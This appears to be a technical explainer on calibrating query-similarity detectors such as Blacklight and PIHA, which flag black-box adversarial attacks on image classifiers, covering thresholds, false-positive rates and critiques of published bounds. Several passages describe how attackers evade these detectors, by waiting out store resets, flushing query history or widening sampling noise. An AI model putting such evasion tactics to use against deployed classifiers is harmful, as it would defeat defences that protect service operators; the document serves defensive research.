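To calibrate a detector, its designer sends it a large set of benign images and records how closely each one matches those already stored. Suppose 10,000 images go through Blacklight. For 9,990 of them, the closest earlier image shares at most 12 hash values. For seven it shares between 13 and 25, and for three it shares more than 25. A threshold of 25 would then flag 0.03% of the images, and a threshold of 12 would flag 0.1%. A designer with a target of 0.1% would choose 12, because it catches the most attacks while meeting that target.

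Chen and colleagues calibrated their detector on the 50,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 training set. They set the distance threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of these pictures, or 50, if they all arrived as queries in random order. The threshold is therefore roughly the 50th smallest of the 50,000 average distances. In another sample of the same kind, seven more or seven fewer pictures might fall below that distance.

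A more serious problem is that the encoder was trained on the same pictures used to set the threshold. Training pushed those pictures apart, so customers' new pictures may lie closer together, and the detector would then flag more than 0.1% of them. Calibrating on pictures that weren't used to train the encoder would avoid this.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a false-positive rate below 0.1%, although some earlier research on detecting adversarial examples accepted about 5%. How low the rate needs to be depends on what happens after a flag, and under this system one flag can end in a ban. If every benign query had an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, a customer who sent 1,000 pictures would have a 63% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The real risk should be lower, because the customer's history is much shorter than the 50,000 pictures used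 for calibration, and the nearest neighbours in a short history tend to be further away.

Li, Shan and colleagues used a mathematical model to set Blacklight's threshold at T = 25 matches, half the fingerprint. They then measured the false positive rate at different thresholds on MNIST, GTSRB, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. At T = 25, it was below 0.1% on all four. According to the first version of their paper, these measurements used the test sets, which contain 10,000 to 50,000 images each.

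A false-positive rate measured on calibration images applies only to traffic that resembles them. Lee and colleagues ran Blacklight with its recommended settings on 5,000 ordinary dataset pictures and 2,000 stills from video cameras, all benign. It wrongly flagged an average of 31% of the benign queries in the CIFAR-10 tests and 42% in the ImageNet tests, and most of the flagged queries were stills. The same threshold had flagged fewer than 0.1% of the pictures in the original calibration.

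Lee and colleagues calibrated their own detector on a mixture of 2,000 stills, 5,000 unrelated pictures and 3,000 queries from the Square attack. Including attack queries lets the designer see what each threshold would catch, at least for that attack. A search over many settings gave a threshold of 33 matching windows out of 45 (73%) for CIFAR-10 and 7 out of 75 (9%) for ImageNet. The team could use a loose threshold because a second check follows the first, but the large difference between the two datasets suggests that a service should recalibrate for each kind of image it handles.

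Hooda and colleagues ran their noise test of Blacklight and PIHA on 100 images at many thresholds. For both detectors, on small and large images, a higher detection rate always came with a higher false positive rate. Moving the threshold only raises or lowers both rates together, so to catch more attacks at the same false positive rate, the designer has to change how the detector encodes or compares images.

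### Why fifty neighbours?

Besides the threshold, Chen's detector needs a value for k, the number of nearest earlier queries whose distances it averages. For each k, Chen and colleagues found the largest distance threshold that kept the false positive rate at 0.1%. A larger threshold makes evasion harder because the attacker has to spread the queries further apart. The threshold rose steeply until k reached about 50 and only slightly after that, so they chose 50.

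The earlier example of a customer who uploads the same photograph twice may explain the curve's shape. Suppose again that unrelated pictures are all a distance of 4 apart, and that slightly more than 0.1% of benign pictures have one exact duplicate in the store. The average distance for a picture with a duplicate is then 4 × (k − 1)/k, and the threshold must stay below that.

| k | Average distance for a picture with one duplicate |
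|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 3.60 |
| 50 | 3.92 |
| 100 | 3.96 |

With k = 1, the duplicates leave no usable threshold. With k = 50, a duplicate lowers the average by only 2%, so the threshold can be almost as loose as it would be without duplicates. Raising k to 100 would add 1% to the permitted distance in this model, but it would also double the number of queries an attacker can send from a new account before the detector can flag anything, and increase the computation for each query.

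### The chance that Blacklight flags a pair

Li, Shan and colleagues derived an upper limit on the probability that Blacklight flags a given pair of images. Each image has N window hashes, of which D differ between the two images. Each image's fingerprint keeps its S largest hashes, and Blacklight flags the pair if the two fingerprints share more than T hashes.

Only a hash that both images contain can produce a match. The number of matches therefore cannot exceed the number of common hashes in the new image's own fingerprint. Because the hash function scatters its outputs at random, that fingerprint is in effect a random draw of S hashes from N. The probability that exactly k of them are common hashes follows the hypergeometric distribution, which also gives the chance of drawing k red balls when someone takes S balls from a bag without putting any back. Adding up every k above the threshold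 gives the limit:

P(flag) ≤ Σ C(N − D, k) · C(D, S − k) / C(N, S), for k from T + 1 to S

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a.

If two images have six window hashes each, four of them in common, and a detector keeps three per image as a fingerprint, there are C(6, 3) = 20 possible fingerprints for each image. The detector flags a pair with at least two matches. Of the 20 fingerprints, C(4, 2) × C(2, 1) = 12 contain exactly two common hashes and C(4, 3) = 4 contain three, so the limit is 16/20, or 80%.

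The true probability is lower because a common hash can be in one image's fingerprint but not the other's. Suppose the common hashes are 90, 70, 40 and 20. The new image also has 80 and 10, so its three largest are 90, 80 and 70. The earlier image also has 95 and 85, so its three largest are 95, 90 and 85. Only 90 matches, because 95 and 85 displace 70 from the earlier image's fingerprint. Li, Shan and colleagues compared the limit with how often Blacklight flagged real pairs of CIFAR-10 queries, and found the two close.

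With the CIFAR-10 settings of N = 3,053 and S = 50, the formula gives these limits for three thresholds.

| Windows in common | T = 15 | T = 25 | T = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 4% |
| 50% | 99.7% | 44% | 0.0002% |
| 30% | 43% | 0.085% | practically 0 |
| 15% | 0.18% | 0.00000007% | practically 0 |

At the default threshold, the limit falls from near certainty to less than 0.1% as the share of common windows drops from 70% to 30%. Image size has little effect. For an ImageNet picture, which has 150,479 windows, the limit at 30% is 0.093% instead of 0.085%.

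An upper limit can guarantee that Blacklight will rarely raise a false positive on two pictures with few windows in common, but it cannot guarantee that Blacklight will flag two attack queries that share many.

Li, Shan and colleagues suggest using the formula to choose T. The service would measure how many windows differ between benign images in the classifier's training data, then pick a threshold that keeps the limit below its target. Their analysis uses the smallest difference between any two benign images, so one pair of exact duplicates would make that difference zero, and no threshold would meet the target. A service would have to exclude duplicates or use the whole range of differences.

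### How false positives grow with the store

A probability of 0.085% for one pair looks safe, but Blacklight compares each query with everything in the store. If p is the chance that a benign query matches any one stored image, and there are n stored images, then

P(false positive) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The formula assumes that comparisons are independent and equally likely to match. The table applies it at T = 25, using the upper limit for p and assuming that every benign pair shares the same fraction of windows.

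| Windows in common | Chance per pair | 1,000 stored | 100,000 stored | 1,000,000 stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.085% | 57% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 25% | 0.0032% | 3.2% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 20% | 0.000038% | 0.04% | 3.7% | 32% |
| 15% | 0.00000007% | 0.00007% | 0.007% | 0.07% |

To keep the false positive rate at 0.1% with a million stored images, the probability p that a benign query matches any one stored image must be about one in a billion. At a threshold of T = 25, this means benign pairs can share at most about 15% of their windows. That limit falls to about 5% at T = 15 and rises to about 40% at T = 40.

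In practice, matches come in groups, so the comparisons are not independent. If a thousand customers have uploaded the same popular picture, the next copy matches a thousand stored images but counts as only one false positive. A fingerprint may also take many of its hashes from a blank border, and then match every stored picture with the same border. For a given average p, this clustering makes the false positive rate lower than the formula predicts. The rate can never exceed n × p, whether or not the comparisons are independent.

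The greater danger is underestimating p by looking only at typical pairs. Suppose a typical benign pair has a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching, but one pair in ten million is a near-duplicate that always matches. The near-duplicates raise the average p to about one in ten million, and the formula then gives a false positive rate of 9.5% with a million stored images. A sample of a few thousand random pairs would probably include no near-duplicates. A better test is to fill the store to its working size and count the flags. Li, Shan and colleagues did this when they sent Blacklight a million ImageNet pictures without clearing the store, and they measured a false positive rate of 0.37%.

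Clearing the store regularly limits n, the number of stored images. While the false positive rate is low, it rises almost in proportion to n, so clearing the store twice as often roughly halves it. The average rate over a period is about half the rate at the end, because the first queries after a reset have almost nothing to match. This formula does not apply directly to Chen's detector, where one close match is not enough to flag a query and the store holds only one customer's queries.

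Clearing the stored hashes often also helps a patient attacker, who can stop after a rejection and resume after the next reset. Li, Shan and colleagues found that the fastest attack they tried this way on CIFAR-10 needed an average of 1,092 resets. That would take about three years with daily resets but about 45 days with hourly ones.

Chen and colleagues considered two ways to limit the query history kept for each customer. Their most effective attack set off 97 detections. If the service keeps each query for 100 hours, avoiding those detections would make the attack take more than a year. If the service keeps the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker can push out the old ones by sending 10,000 unrelated images for each detection to be avoided. That would take about 970,000 queries, which they priced at roughly $1,500 at the rates of a commercial image service, compared with about $20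 without a detector.

### Loosening Blacklight from 25 matches to 15

Li, Shan and colleagues tested a looser threshold against attackers allowed to alter the image much more than usual. For the Boundary Attack and HSJA, they measured the change as a normalised L2 distance, the root-mean-square change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest limit they tested, 0.2, is four times the standard one and corresponds to 51 brightness steps out of 255. The table gives the attack detection rate on CIFAR-10.

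| Attack and threshold | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.15 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary, T = 25 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 40% |
| Boundary, T = 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| HSJA, T = 25 | 100% | 100% | 55% | 40% |
| HSJA, T = 15 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 40% |

Blacklight detected every run of ECO and of both versions of NES at T = 25 and at T = 15. Lowering the threshold from 25 to 15 raised the false positive rate from 0.0% to 0.74%.

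Each percentage comes from only 20 runs. For the Boundary Attack at a budget of 0.2, the number of detected runs rose from 8 to 19, a change too large to plausibly be due to chance. For HSJA at 0.15, it rose from 11 to 16, which is much weaker evidence of a real change. With 20 runs, a measured rate of 55% is compatible with a true rate of about 34% to 74%, and a measured rate of 80% with about 58% to 92%. The first version of the paper gave 70% instead of 80% for the same test, a difference of two runs.

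The looser threshold made no difference to HSJA at the largest budget. If the researchers applied both thresholds to the same runs, no query in the 12 undetected runs had more than 15 matches before the attack succeeded. With a budget that large, the attack can probably finish before it needs queries that are close together. Li, Shan and colleagues note that such budgets exceed the distance between some pairs of benign pictures. An image altered that much could be as far from the original as a different photograph, so missing these attacks may matter less than it appears from the percentages.

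The paper also reports the T = 15 test on the other three datasets, using ECO and HSJA. Blacklight again detected every run of ECO, and every run of HSJA up to a budget of 0.1. At 0.2, it detected 40% of HSJA runs on MNIST, 50% on GTSRB and 85% on ImageNet. The paper gives no T = 25 results for these datasets at large budgets, so it is unclear how much of this detection came from the looser threshold.

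Li, Shan and colleagues call the rise in false positives small. At a rate of 0.74%, a service that receives a million benign queries a day would wrongly reject 7,400 of them. The rate could also be much higher with a larger store. If they measured it by comparing each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures with all the others, the average chance of a match was about 7 in ten million per pair. With a million stored images, the formula that assumes independent matches would then give a false positive rate of 52%. Clustering would lower the true figure, perhaps by a lot, but a service should not assume that a rate measured on 10,000 pictures will hold for a million.

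Loosening the threshold did not improve detection at the standard budget in this test, because detection was already at 100%. It might have increased coverage, but coverage at T = 15 was not reported. Lee and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to the detector have defeated published thresholds.

### Other settings that act as thresholds

T specifies how many matches are too many, but the bin width q and the window length w affect how many matches there are to count. For noise that moves pixel values by E|δ| steps on average, the earlier formula for the chance that a window survives is close to

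e^(−w · E|δ| / q)

as long as the moves are small compared with the bins. Only the ratio of w to q matters here, so doubling the bin width has almost the same effect as halving the window.

The table shows how each setting changes the chance that Blacklight flags a noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the estimates combine the window calculation with the hypergeometric formula.

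| Setting | q | w | T | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 50 | 20 | 25 | 14% |
| Fewer matches required | 50 | 20 | 15 | 96% |
| Wider bins | 100 | 20 | 25 | 99% |
| Shorter windows | 50 | 10 | 25 | 99% |

All three changes loosen the detector by a similar amount and make it more likely to flag benign pictures that differ only slightly from each other, such as neighbouring video frames. This fits the effects of q and w that Li, Shan and colleagues measured. They recommend making w as small as the target false positive rate allows.

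Increasing the fingerprint size S while keeping the threshold T at half of S reduces both missed attacks and false positives, because a larger fingerprint estimates the share of common windows more accurately.

| S | T | Flagged with 70% of windows in common | Flagged with 30% of windows in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 85% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 10 | 95% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 25 | 99.8% | 0.085% |
| 100 | 50 | over 99.9% | 0.0006% |

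These figures are again upper limits, but they are consistent with the finding that false positives became noticeable when S fell below about 20. A larger fingerprint needs more storage and lookup time, both of which grow in proportion to S. Changing S while leaving T at 25 also moves the threshold as a fraction of the fingerprint. With S = 100, 25 matches are only a quarter of the fingerprint, so the detector becomes much looser, and with S = 25 it can never flag anything.

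Lee and colleagues showed how much detection a service can lose by tightening these settings. They searched for the Blacklight settings with the highest accuracy on their mixture of dataset pictures, video stills and attack queries, and the best settings had a smaller q. Benign queries outnumbered attack queries, so settings with few false positives tended to score higher. The table gives averages over five attacks.

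| Dataset and settings | Benign queries flagged | Attack queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, recommended | 31% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, retuned | 0% | 67% |
| ImageNet, recommended | 42% | 91% |
| ImageNet, retuned | 0% | 54% |

Narrower bins stopped Blacklight from matching the video stills, but they also made it miss many of the attack queries. With the retuned settings, if the service rejected only flagged queries, it would answer about a third of the attack queries on CIFAR-10, up from 3%, and nearly half on ImageNet, up from 9%.

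## Is there a limit on what any threshold can achieve?

When Lee and colleagues retuned Blacklight to flag no benign queries, it missed between a third and a half of the attack queries. Hooda and colleagues asked whether any choice of code and threshold could avoid such a loss. Their 2023 paper derives upper bounds on the detection rate for a given false positive rate, then measures how Blacklight and PIHA behave in practice.

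They use "detection rate" to mean the chance that the detector flags one noisy copy of a stored image. This corresponds to detection coverage, not the attack detection rate.

### Rounding the whole image

The first bound applies to a detector much cruder than Blacklight. It rounds every value in the image to the nearest whole number,

H(x) = ⌊x + 0.5⌋

and flags a query only if all the rounded values equal those of an earlier query. The unit of measurement is one bin. Noise with a standard deviation β of 0.1 is therefore a tenth of a bin, or 5 brightness steps if the bins are 50 steps wide.

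In the model, benign images are spread out in a way that favors the defender. Each image has its own point p on an integer grid, and its values scatter around p with standard deviation σ. An image causes a false positive if this scatter moves it from its own cell into another image's cell, so the false positive rate α_fp is the probability that H(x) differs from p.

The attacker takes a benign image x and adds Gaussian noise δ to every value, as NES does. The detector misses the copy if x and x + δ round to different numbers. One way for that to happen is for x to lie in its own cell and x + δ to lie outside it, so

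P(miss) ≥ P(x + δ leaves the cell, given that x is in it) × P(x is in the cell)

The second factor is 1 − α_fp. The first is smallest when x lies exactly at the centre of the cell. From there, the copy leaves the cell if at least one value moves by more than half a bin. The detection rate α_det therefore satisfies

α_det ≤ 1 − P(at least one value moves by more than half a bin) × (1 − α_fp)

The derivation is sound up to this point, but the last step contains a mistake. Hooda and colleagues replace the remaining probability with (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))^d, where d is the number of values in the image and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The expression in brackets is the chance that one particular value moves by more than half a bin. Raising it to the power d gives the chance that every value does so, when a single one is enough. If an image had two values and each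 had a 10% chance of leaving its bin, the printed formula would give 1%, while the correct answer is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. The correct expression is

1 − (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^d

The two agree only when d = 1. With the correction, the bound becomes

α_det ≤ α_fp + (1 − α_fp) × (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^d

The table gives this ceiling for a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072 and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Noise β, in bins | Chance that one value leaves its bin | Ceiling on detection |
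|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.00006% | 99.8% |
| 0.12 | 0.003% | 91% |
| 0.15 | 0.09% | 7% |
| 0.20 | 1.2% | 0.1% |

At β = 0.2, the ceiling is practically equal to the false positive rate, so the detector is no more likely to flag an attack query than a benign one. The printed formula gives a ceiling of almost exactly 100% in all four rows, and this would not drop noticeably until the noise was hundreds of bins wide. The formula also makes the ceiling rise with image size, when it should fall because a larger image has more values that could leave their bins.

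Hooda and colleagues conclude from the formula that a lower false positive rate lowers the ceiling on detection. That is true of the ceiling, but in this model the actual detection rate rises as the false positive rate falls. The model has no adjustable threshold, and only the scatter σ changes the false positive rate. With β = 0.1 and no scatter, every image lies at the centre of its cell, the false positive rate is zero and the detector flags 99.8% of noisy copies. With σ = 0.1, the false positive rate rises to 0.18% and detection falls to about 29%, because many images now have a value close to the edge of a bin. A trade-off appears only if the designer widens the bins, which keeps more noisy copies in the same cell as the original but also puts more unrelated images there.

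### Why matching part of an image helps

The corrected bound explains why a detector should not require whole images to match. At β = 0.2, if all 3,072 values in an image start at the centres of their bins, the chance that they all stay in their bins is about 2 in 10¹⁷. A window of 20 values has a 78% chance of staying unchanged, so Blacklight would find about 39 of 50 hash values in common and flag the copy.

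Real photographs do worse than this because their pixel values can lie anywhere in a bin. Chen and colleagues started NES with a sampling radius of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. With noise of that size, and if the service accepts fractional pixel values, the chance that the whole rounded image stays the same is about four in a million, but Blacklight should still find about 46 matches out of 50.

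The rounding model leaves out the fact that, under partial matching, unrelated pictures can also share some of their windows. The detector therefore needs a threshold for how many shared windows are too many. As a result, the bound for whole-image matching does not limit Blacklight.

### A bound for any measure of distance

The second theorem is meant to cover detectors in general. It supposes that the detector computes a code H(x) for each image and flags a query if its code is within a distance τ of an earlier one. It also assumes that two positive constants, K_L and K_U, tie distances between codes to distances between images:

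K_L × ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U × ‖x₁ − x₂‖

These are called Lipschitz constants. If K_L is 0.5 and K_U is 2, two images at a distance of 3 must have codes between 1.5 and 6 apart. The lower constant ensures that different images have different codes, and the upper one limits how far apart the codes can be for a given distance between the images.

Suppose the detector flags a noisy copy. The codes are then at most τ apart, so by the left-hand inequality the noise can be no longer than τ/K_L. This gives

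α_det ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ τ/K_L)

A designer would like to raise τ until this probability is close to 1, but false positives limit how far τ can go. By the right-hand inequality, the detector flags every pair of benign images that are within τ/K_U of each other. The false positive rate here is the chance of a match between two random benign images, so

α_fp ≥ P(‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ τ/K_U)

Markov's inequality turns this into a limit on τ. It states that a quantity that is never negative and has mean M exceeds a with probability at most M/a. If pairs of images are 20 apart on average, for instance, no more than half of them can be over 40 apart. With M as the average distance between benign images,

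1 − α_fp ≤ P(‖x₁ − x₂‖ > τ/K_U) ≤ M × K_U/τ

and therefore τ ≤ K_U × M/(1 − α_fp). Putting the largest permitted τ into the first inequality gives the theorem:

α_det ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) × M/(1 − α_fp) )

The length of Gaussian noise, divided by β, follows a chi distribution with d degrees of freedom, so Hooda and colleagues write the probability with gamma functions.

### How low is the ceiling?

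In an image with thousands of values, the length of the noise is almost constant, at about β√d, so the ceiling stays close to 100% until β√d reaches the limit on the right, then drops abruptly.

The paper gives no figure for M, but it can be estimated roughly. If pixel values have a standard deviation of a quarter of the full range, the values of two unrelated pictures typically differ by 0.25 × √2, or about 0.35. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so M is about 0.35 × √3,072 = 19.4. In the strictest case, where K_U equals K_L, the ceiling at a false positive rate of 0.1% is about 99% for β = 0.34 and about 2% for β = 0.36.

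Noise that strong moves a typical value by more than a quarter of the pixel range and hides most of the picture. At any noise level an attacker would use, the theorem does not rule out a detector that flags everything. The false positive rate also has little effect. Accepting a rate of 10% instead of 0.1% raises the drop only from 0.35 to 0.39. If K_U is twice K_L, the drop rises to 0.70.

The limit is loose mainly because Markov's inequality uses only the average distance between benign images, whereas false positives come from the closest pairs. Measured distances would give a much tighter limit. If one benign pair in a thousand is less than 5 apart, a detector with equal constants can set τ/K_U no higher than 5 at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The ceiling then drops at about β = 0.09. Chen and colleagues found a similar threshold, 5.069, for their simpler detector, which compared pixels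 directly and so had equal constants, although it averaged over fifty neighbours.

The assumption that K_L is positive is a more basic problem. Any continuous function that turns 3,072 numbers into 256 must give some different images the same code. The distance between those codes is zero, so no positive K_L exists. The assumption therefore fails for the encoder that Chen and colleagues trained, and for any other continuous encoder whose code has fewer numbers than the image. Blacklight and PIHA have neither a positive lower bound nor a finite upper bound on how much the code changes relative to the image, because a small change within the bins can leave the code unchanged, and an arbitrarily small change at the edge of a bin can alter it.

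### Does a larger ratio mean better detection?

Hooda and colleagues acknowledged that the codes of Blacklight and PIHA are not continuous, and estimated the two constants by experiment. They made 10,000 pairs of an image and a noisy copy, with β = 0.01, and divided the distance between the codes by the distance between the images. On ImageNet, this ratio varied more for PIHA than for Blacklight. They took this to suggest that K_U/K_L is larger for PIHA, which would give it a higher ceiling and could allow better detection. PIHA had higher detection rates in their comparison.

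The inference is weak because a detector can have a higher ceiling and still perform far below it. Suppose a detector compares raw pixel values but weights one of them a million times as heavily as the rest. Its ratio is a million, so its ceiling is 100% at any realistic noise level, but in effect it compares a single value. To keep false positives at 0.1%, it could tolerate a difference of only about 0.0004 in that value, and it would then flag about 3.5% of copies with noise of 0.01. An unweighted comparison, with a ratio of 1, would flag nearly all of them.

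The experiment also measured only how the codes respond to noise. A useful detector needs codes that change little when the attacker adds noise and a lot when the attacker sends a different picture. Comparing those two distances would predict a detector's performance better than the spread of the noise distances does. With only two detectors tested, PIHA's better results could have many causes other than the ratio.

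### Blacklight and PIHA under noise

The trade-off curves do not depend on either theorem. To estimate false positive rates at many thresholds, Hooda and colleagues drew a million images at random from ImageNet and another million from TinyImages, a collection of nearly 80 million 32-by-32 pictures from which CIFAR-10 was taken. For PIHA on ImageNet, they extrapolated from 100,000 images. To measure detection, they added noise to 100 images at each of four strengths.

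Loosening a detector's threshold can only add flags, so the detection and false positive rates would rise together with any detector that has a threshold, though the paper presents this as confirmation of its theorems. The effect of noise is more informative. As the noise grew, both detectors produced more false positives when set to detect the same share of noisy copies. PIHA could reach higher detection rates than Blacklight on the small images. On ImageNet, both deteriorated once β exceeded 0.01.

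Blacklight's decline on ImageNet roughly matches the earlier window calculation. Blacklight uses 50-value windows on ImageNet and 20-value windows on small images, and noise breaks the longer windows far more often. The difference between the two datasets therefore reflects the designers' choice of window length at least as much as the images.

PIHA uses blocks of 7 by 7 pixels on both small and large images. In a large photograph, each block covers a much smaller part of the scene, so neighbouring blocks probably have more similar colours and noise can more easily reverse a comparison between them. Noise of 0.02 should leave about 85% of the block codes unchanged if the average hues of neighbouring blocks differ by 10°, but about 20% if they differ by 1°.

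A hundred images are enough to show large differences but not small ones. For example, a measured detection rate of 90% could mean a true rate of anywhere from about 83% to 94%. The extrapolated false positive rates are even less certain, because they depend on how many near-duplicates the other 900,000 images contain.

Wang and colleagues cite the paper as showing that all existing query-similarity detectors have a poor trade-off. The paper tested only two of them, using random noise rather than complete attacks. Real attacks use more cleverly chosen queries, and Lee and colleagues report getting past Blacklight with a modified Boundary Attack.

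### What wider noise costs the attacker

Judging by these curves, an attacker can avoid detection more easily by using wider noise. Hooda and colleagues argue that wider noise also gives a worse estimate of the gradient, and they support this with a theorem and an experiment.

The theorem concerns k random noise patterns, which form the rows of a matrix G, and the true gradient ∇. It states that the length of G∇ is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the length of ∇ with probability at least

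1 − 2 exp(−k − (1 + ε)/(2β²))

This cannot be right for small β. If ∇ has length 1, each entry of G∇ has variance β², so the squared length of G∇ is kβ² on average. With k = 50 patterns and β = 0.01, the squared length is 0.005 and the length is about 0.07, but according to the theorem the length is almost certainly close to 1.

The error is in the supporting lemma. Its proof bounds the chance that G∇ is too long, then doubles the result to cover the chance that it is too short. The doubling fails for small β, because G∇ is then almost certain to be too short. The bound on the chance that G∇ is too long is also wrong. With two patterns, the exact chance that the squared length exceeds 1 + ε is exp(−(1 + ε)/(2β²)), and the lemma's bound is only about a quarter of that.

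The argument would still fail if the algebra were corrected, because the lemma omits why wide noise does harm. An attacker divides each measured change in the loss by the size of the noise. If the loss were linear, β would cancel and wide noise would work as well as narrow noise. Wide noise gives worse estimates because the loss curves, so a distant query reflects a different slope.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), the paper that introduced HSJA, has a theorem that includes this curvature. HSJA estimates the gradient at a point on the decision boundary by sending queries at a distance r from it in random directions. The angle between the average estimate and the true gradient ∇S satisfies

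cos(angle) ≥ 1 − 9L²r²d²/(8‖∇S‖²)

where L limits how quickly the gradient changes from place to place. Doubling the distance quadruples the permitted error. Like the other bounds, this one is a guarantee that gets weaker, which does not prove that the estimate gets worse. It also describes the average over infinitely many queries, so it leaves out random error.

Queries can also be too close. HSJA finds the boundary by repeated halving and always stops slightly to one side of it. If r is smaller than the remaining gap, every query gets the same label and the attacker learns nothing. The paper recommends setting r to the current distance from the original image divided by d. For a CIFAR-10 image at a distance of 5, that changes a typical value by about 0.00003 of the pixel range, far less than one brightness step.

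*A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (2019) studies the same problem outside image classification. It gives conditions on the sampling radius and the number of samples that guarantee an accurate gradient, and finds that random sampling can need considerably more samples than methodical approaches such as changing one value at a time. Blacklight would very easily catch an attacker who changed one value at a time, since each change affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows in a CIFAR-10 image.

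Hooda's paper measured the effect directly by estimating gradients with different amounts of noise, taking a step along each and recording how much the classifier's loss rose. Wider noise produced smaller increases. This result does not rely on the lemma, and it supports the claim that each step becomes less useful. It does not show how many extra steps would compensate for the smaller increases, or whether the detector would flag those steps.

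*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) reports how often whole attacks fail at different levels of sampling noise. On ImageNet, with a limit of 10,000 queries and any wrong label counting as a success, widening the noise from 0.01 to 0.05 raised NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%. The failure rate of Bandit, another score-based attack that estimates gradients, rose from 5.0% to 25.7%. About three-quarters of the attacks still succeeded with the wider noise. At noise of 0.05, Blacklight should find practically no matching hash values between a noisy copy and the original, but it could still catch other queries, such as those that check whether the current image already fools the classifier.

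An earlier test by Li and colleagues seems to suggest that adding noise hinders attacks much more. In the first version of the Blacklight paper, they added Gaussian noise to every query of five attacks on CIFAR-10 and ran each combination of attack and noise level 20 times. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded at each standard deviation of the noise.

| Attack | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
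|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES with scores | 85% | 80% | 60% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| NES with labels | 25% | 20% | 15% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Boundary | 90% | 90% | 90% | 85% | 45% | 0% |
| ECO | 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HSJA | 95% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 0% |

Blacklight detected every attack that succeeded. Score-based NES never succeeded at a noise level of 0.01, whereas in the other study it failed only 5% of the time at that level.

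The two studies set different tasks and also used noise differently. NES multiplies each measured loss by the noise pattern that produced it, so when an attacker widens that noise, the formula accounts for the change. Li and colleagues added further noise, which altered the classifier's outputs without entering the formula. *Random Noise Defense* uses the same effect to protect a classifier, by adding noise to each query before classifying it. Its theoretical upper limit on the number of queries needed grows with (ν/μ + 0.71)², where ν is the extra noise and μ is the attacker's own sampling noise. If NES samples at 0.001, extra noise of 0.01 raises that limit about 230-fold.

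This also fits the sharp fall in HSJA's success at noise of only 0.0005, which is more than ten times the change its queries would normally make to a value. Li and colleagues' results therefore show that carelessly added noise ruins an attack, but they are weak evidence about an attacker who widens the sampling radius instead.

### Codes that measure distance reliably

Cryptographers have studied how long hash codes must be for a program to test the distance between inputs without mistakes. A property-preserving hash compresses two inputs separately, and a program can then decide from the two codes alone whether the inputs are within a set distance. Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin (2021), in *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions*, built one for the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two inputs differ. Even someone who knows the hash function cannot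 feasibly find inputs for which it gives the wrong answer, provided that certain lattice problems are hard. They also proved a minimum length for any such code, and their own codes are not much longer.

*Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar, 2025) extends the idea to images. Its hash adds up all the increases in pixel value between two images and, separately, all the decreases, and tests whether both totals are below t/2. An attacker cannot make it miss a pair that meets this condition, except with negligible probability. It is also very unlikely to match ordinary images that are further apart, but this guarantee does not cover images that an attacker has chosen to cause a false match.

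Known lower bounds suggest that a perceptual hash cannot make the chance of a miss negligible if it must give similar images identical codes. Property-preserving hashing avoids this problem by using a separate procedure to compare codes that may differ, but the codes must then carry enough information to measure the distance between the images.

Their code takes t × log₂ n bits for an image of n values. For a CIFAR-10 picture and noise of 0.001, t would have to be about 625 brightness steps in total, which gives a code of about 900 bytes. At noise of about 0.0034, the code would be as long as the 3,072-byte picture. Blacklight's fingerprint stays at 1,600 bytes and, by the earlier estimate, still matches an average pair at noise of 0.008, but the match isn't guaranteed.

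Computation time is another obstacle. For a 224-by-224 colour image divided into 1,000 blocks, the test took 0.0128 seconds per block when pixel values changed by up to 1%, and up to 0.2641 seconds for changes of up to 14%. Testing the blocks one after another would take between 13 seconds and more than 4 minutes for a single pair of images. Asghar and colleagues note that the blocks can be tested in parallel, but a query-similarity detector may have to check a million stored images.

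Such a code would remove the errors caused by compressing an image, but it would not change the distances between images. If two successive images from a security camera are as close as two attack queries, the detector will still flag the second image.

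## How often are ordinary users flagged by mistake?

Blacklight's false positive rate of less than 0.1% on research datasets is a poor guide to its rate on customer traffic. The benign pictures in those datasets are mostly distinct, because the people who compile them usually want variety. Customers, however, upload the same photograph twice, take a burst of five pictures of one scene, scan the same printed form every week, or connect a fixed camera that sends a frame every second.

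An exact copy shares all 50 hash values with the original, so Blacklight flags it at any threshold T. If a tenth of benign queries are exact copies of stored images, the false positive rate is at least 10% at every threshold.

### How repetitive is real traffic?

No operator of an image classifier seems to have published how often its customers send similar pictures, or how often a detector flags them. The nearest evidence comes from chatbots that accept images. Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *VisionArena*, released 230,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a free website where visitors question AI models and vote on the answers. In a set of 30,000 conversations that excludes the site's sample pictures, the number of distinct images was 76.4% of the number of conversations, so nearly a quarter of the conversations reused a picture.

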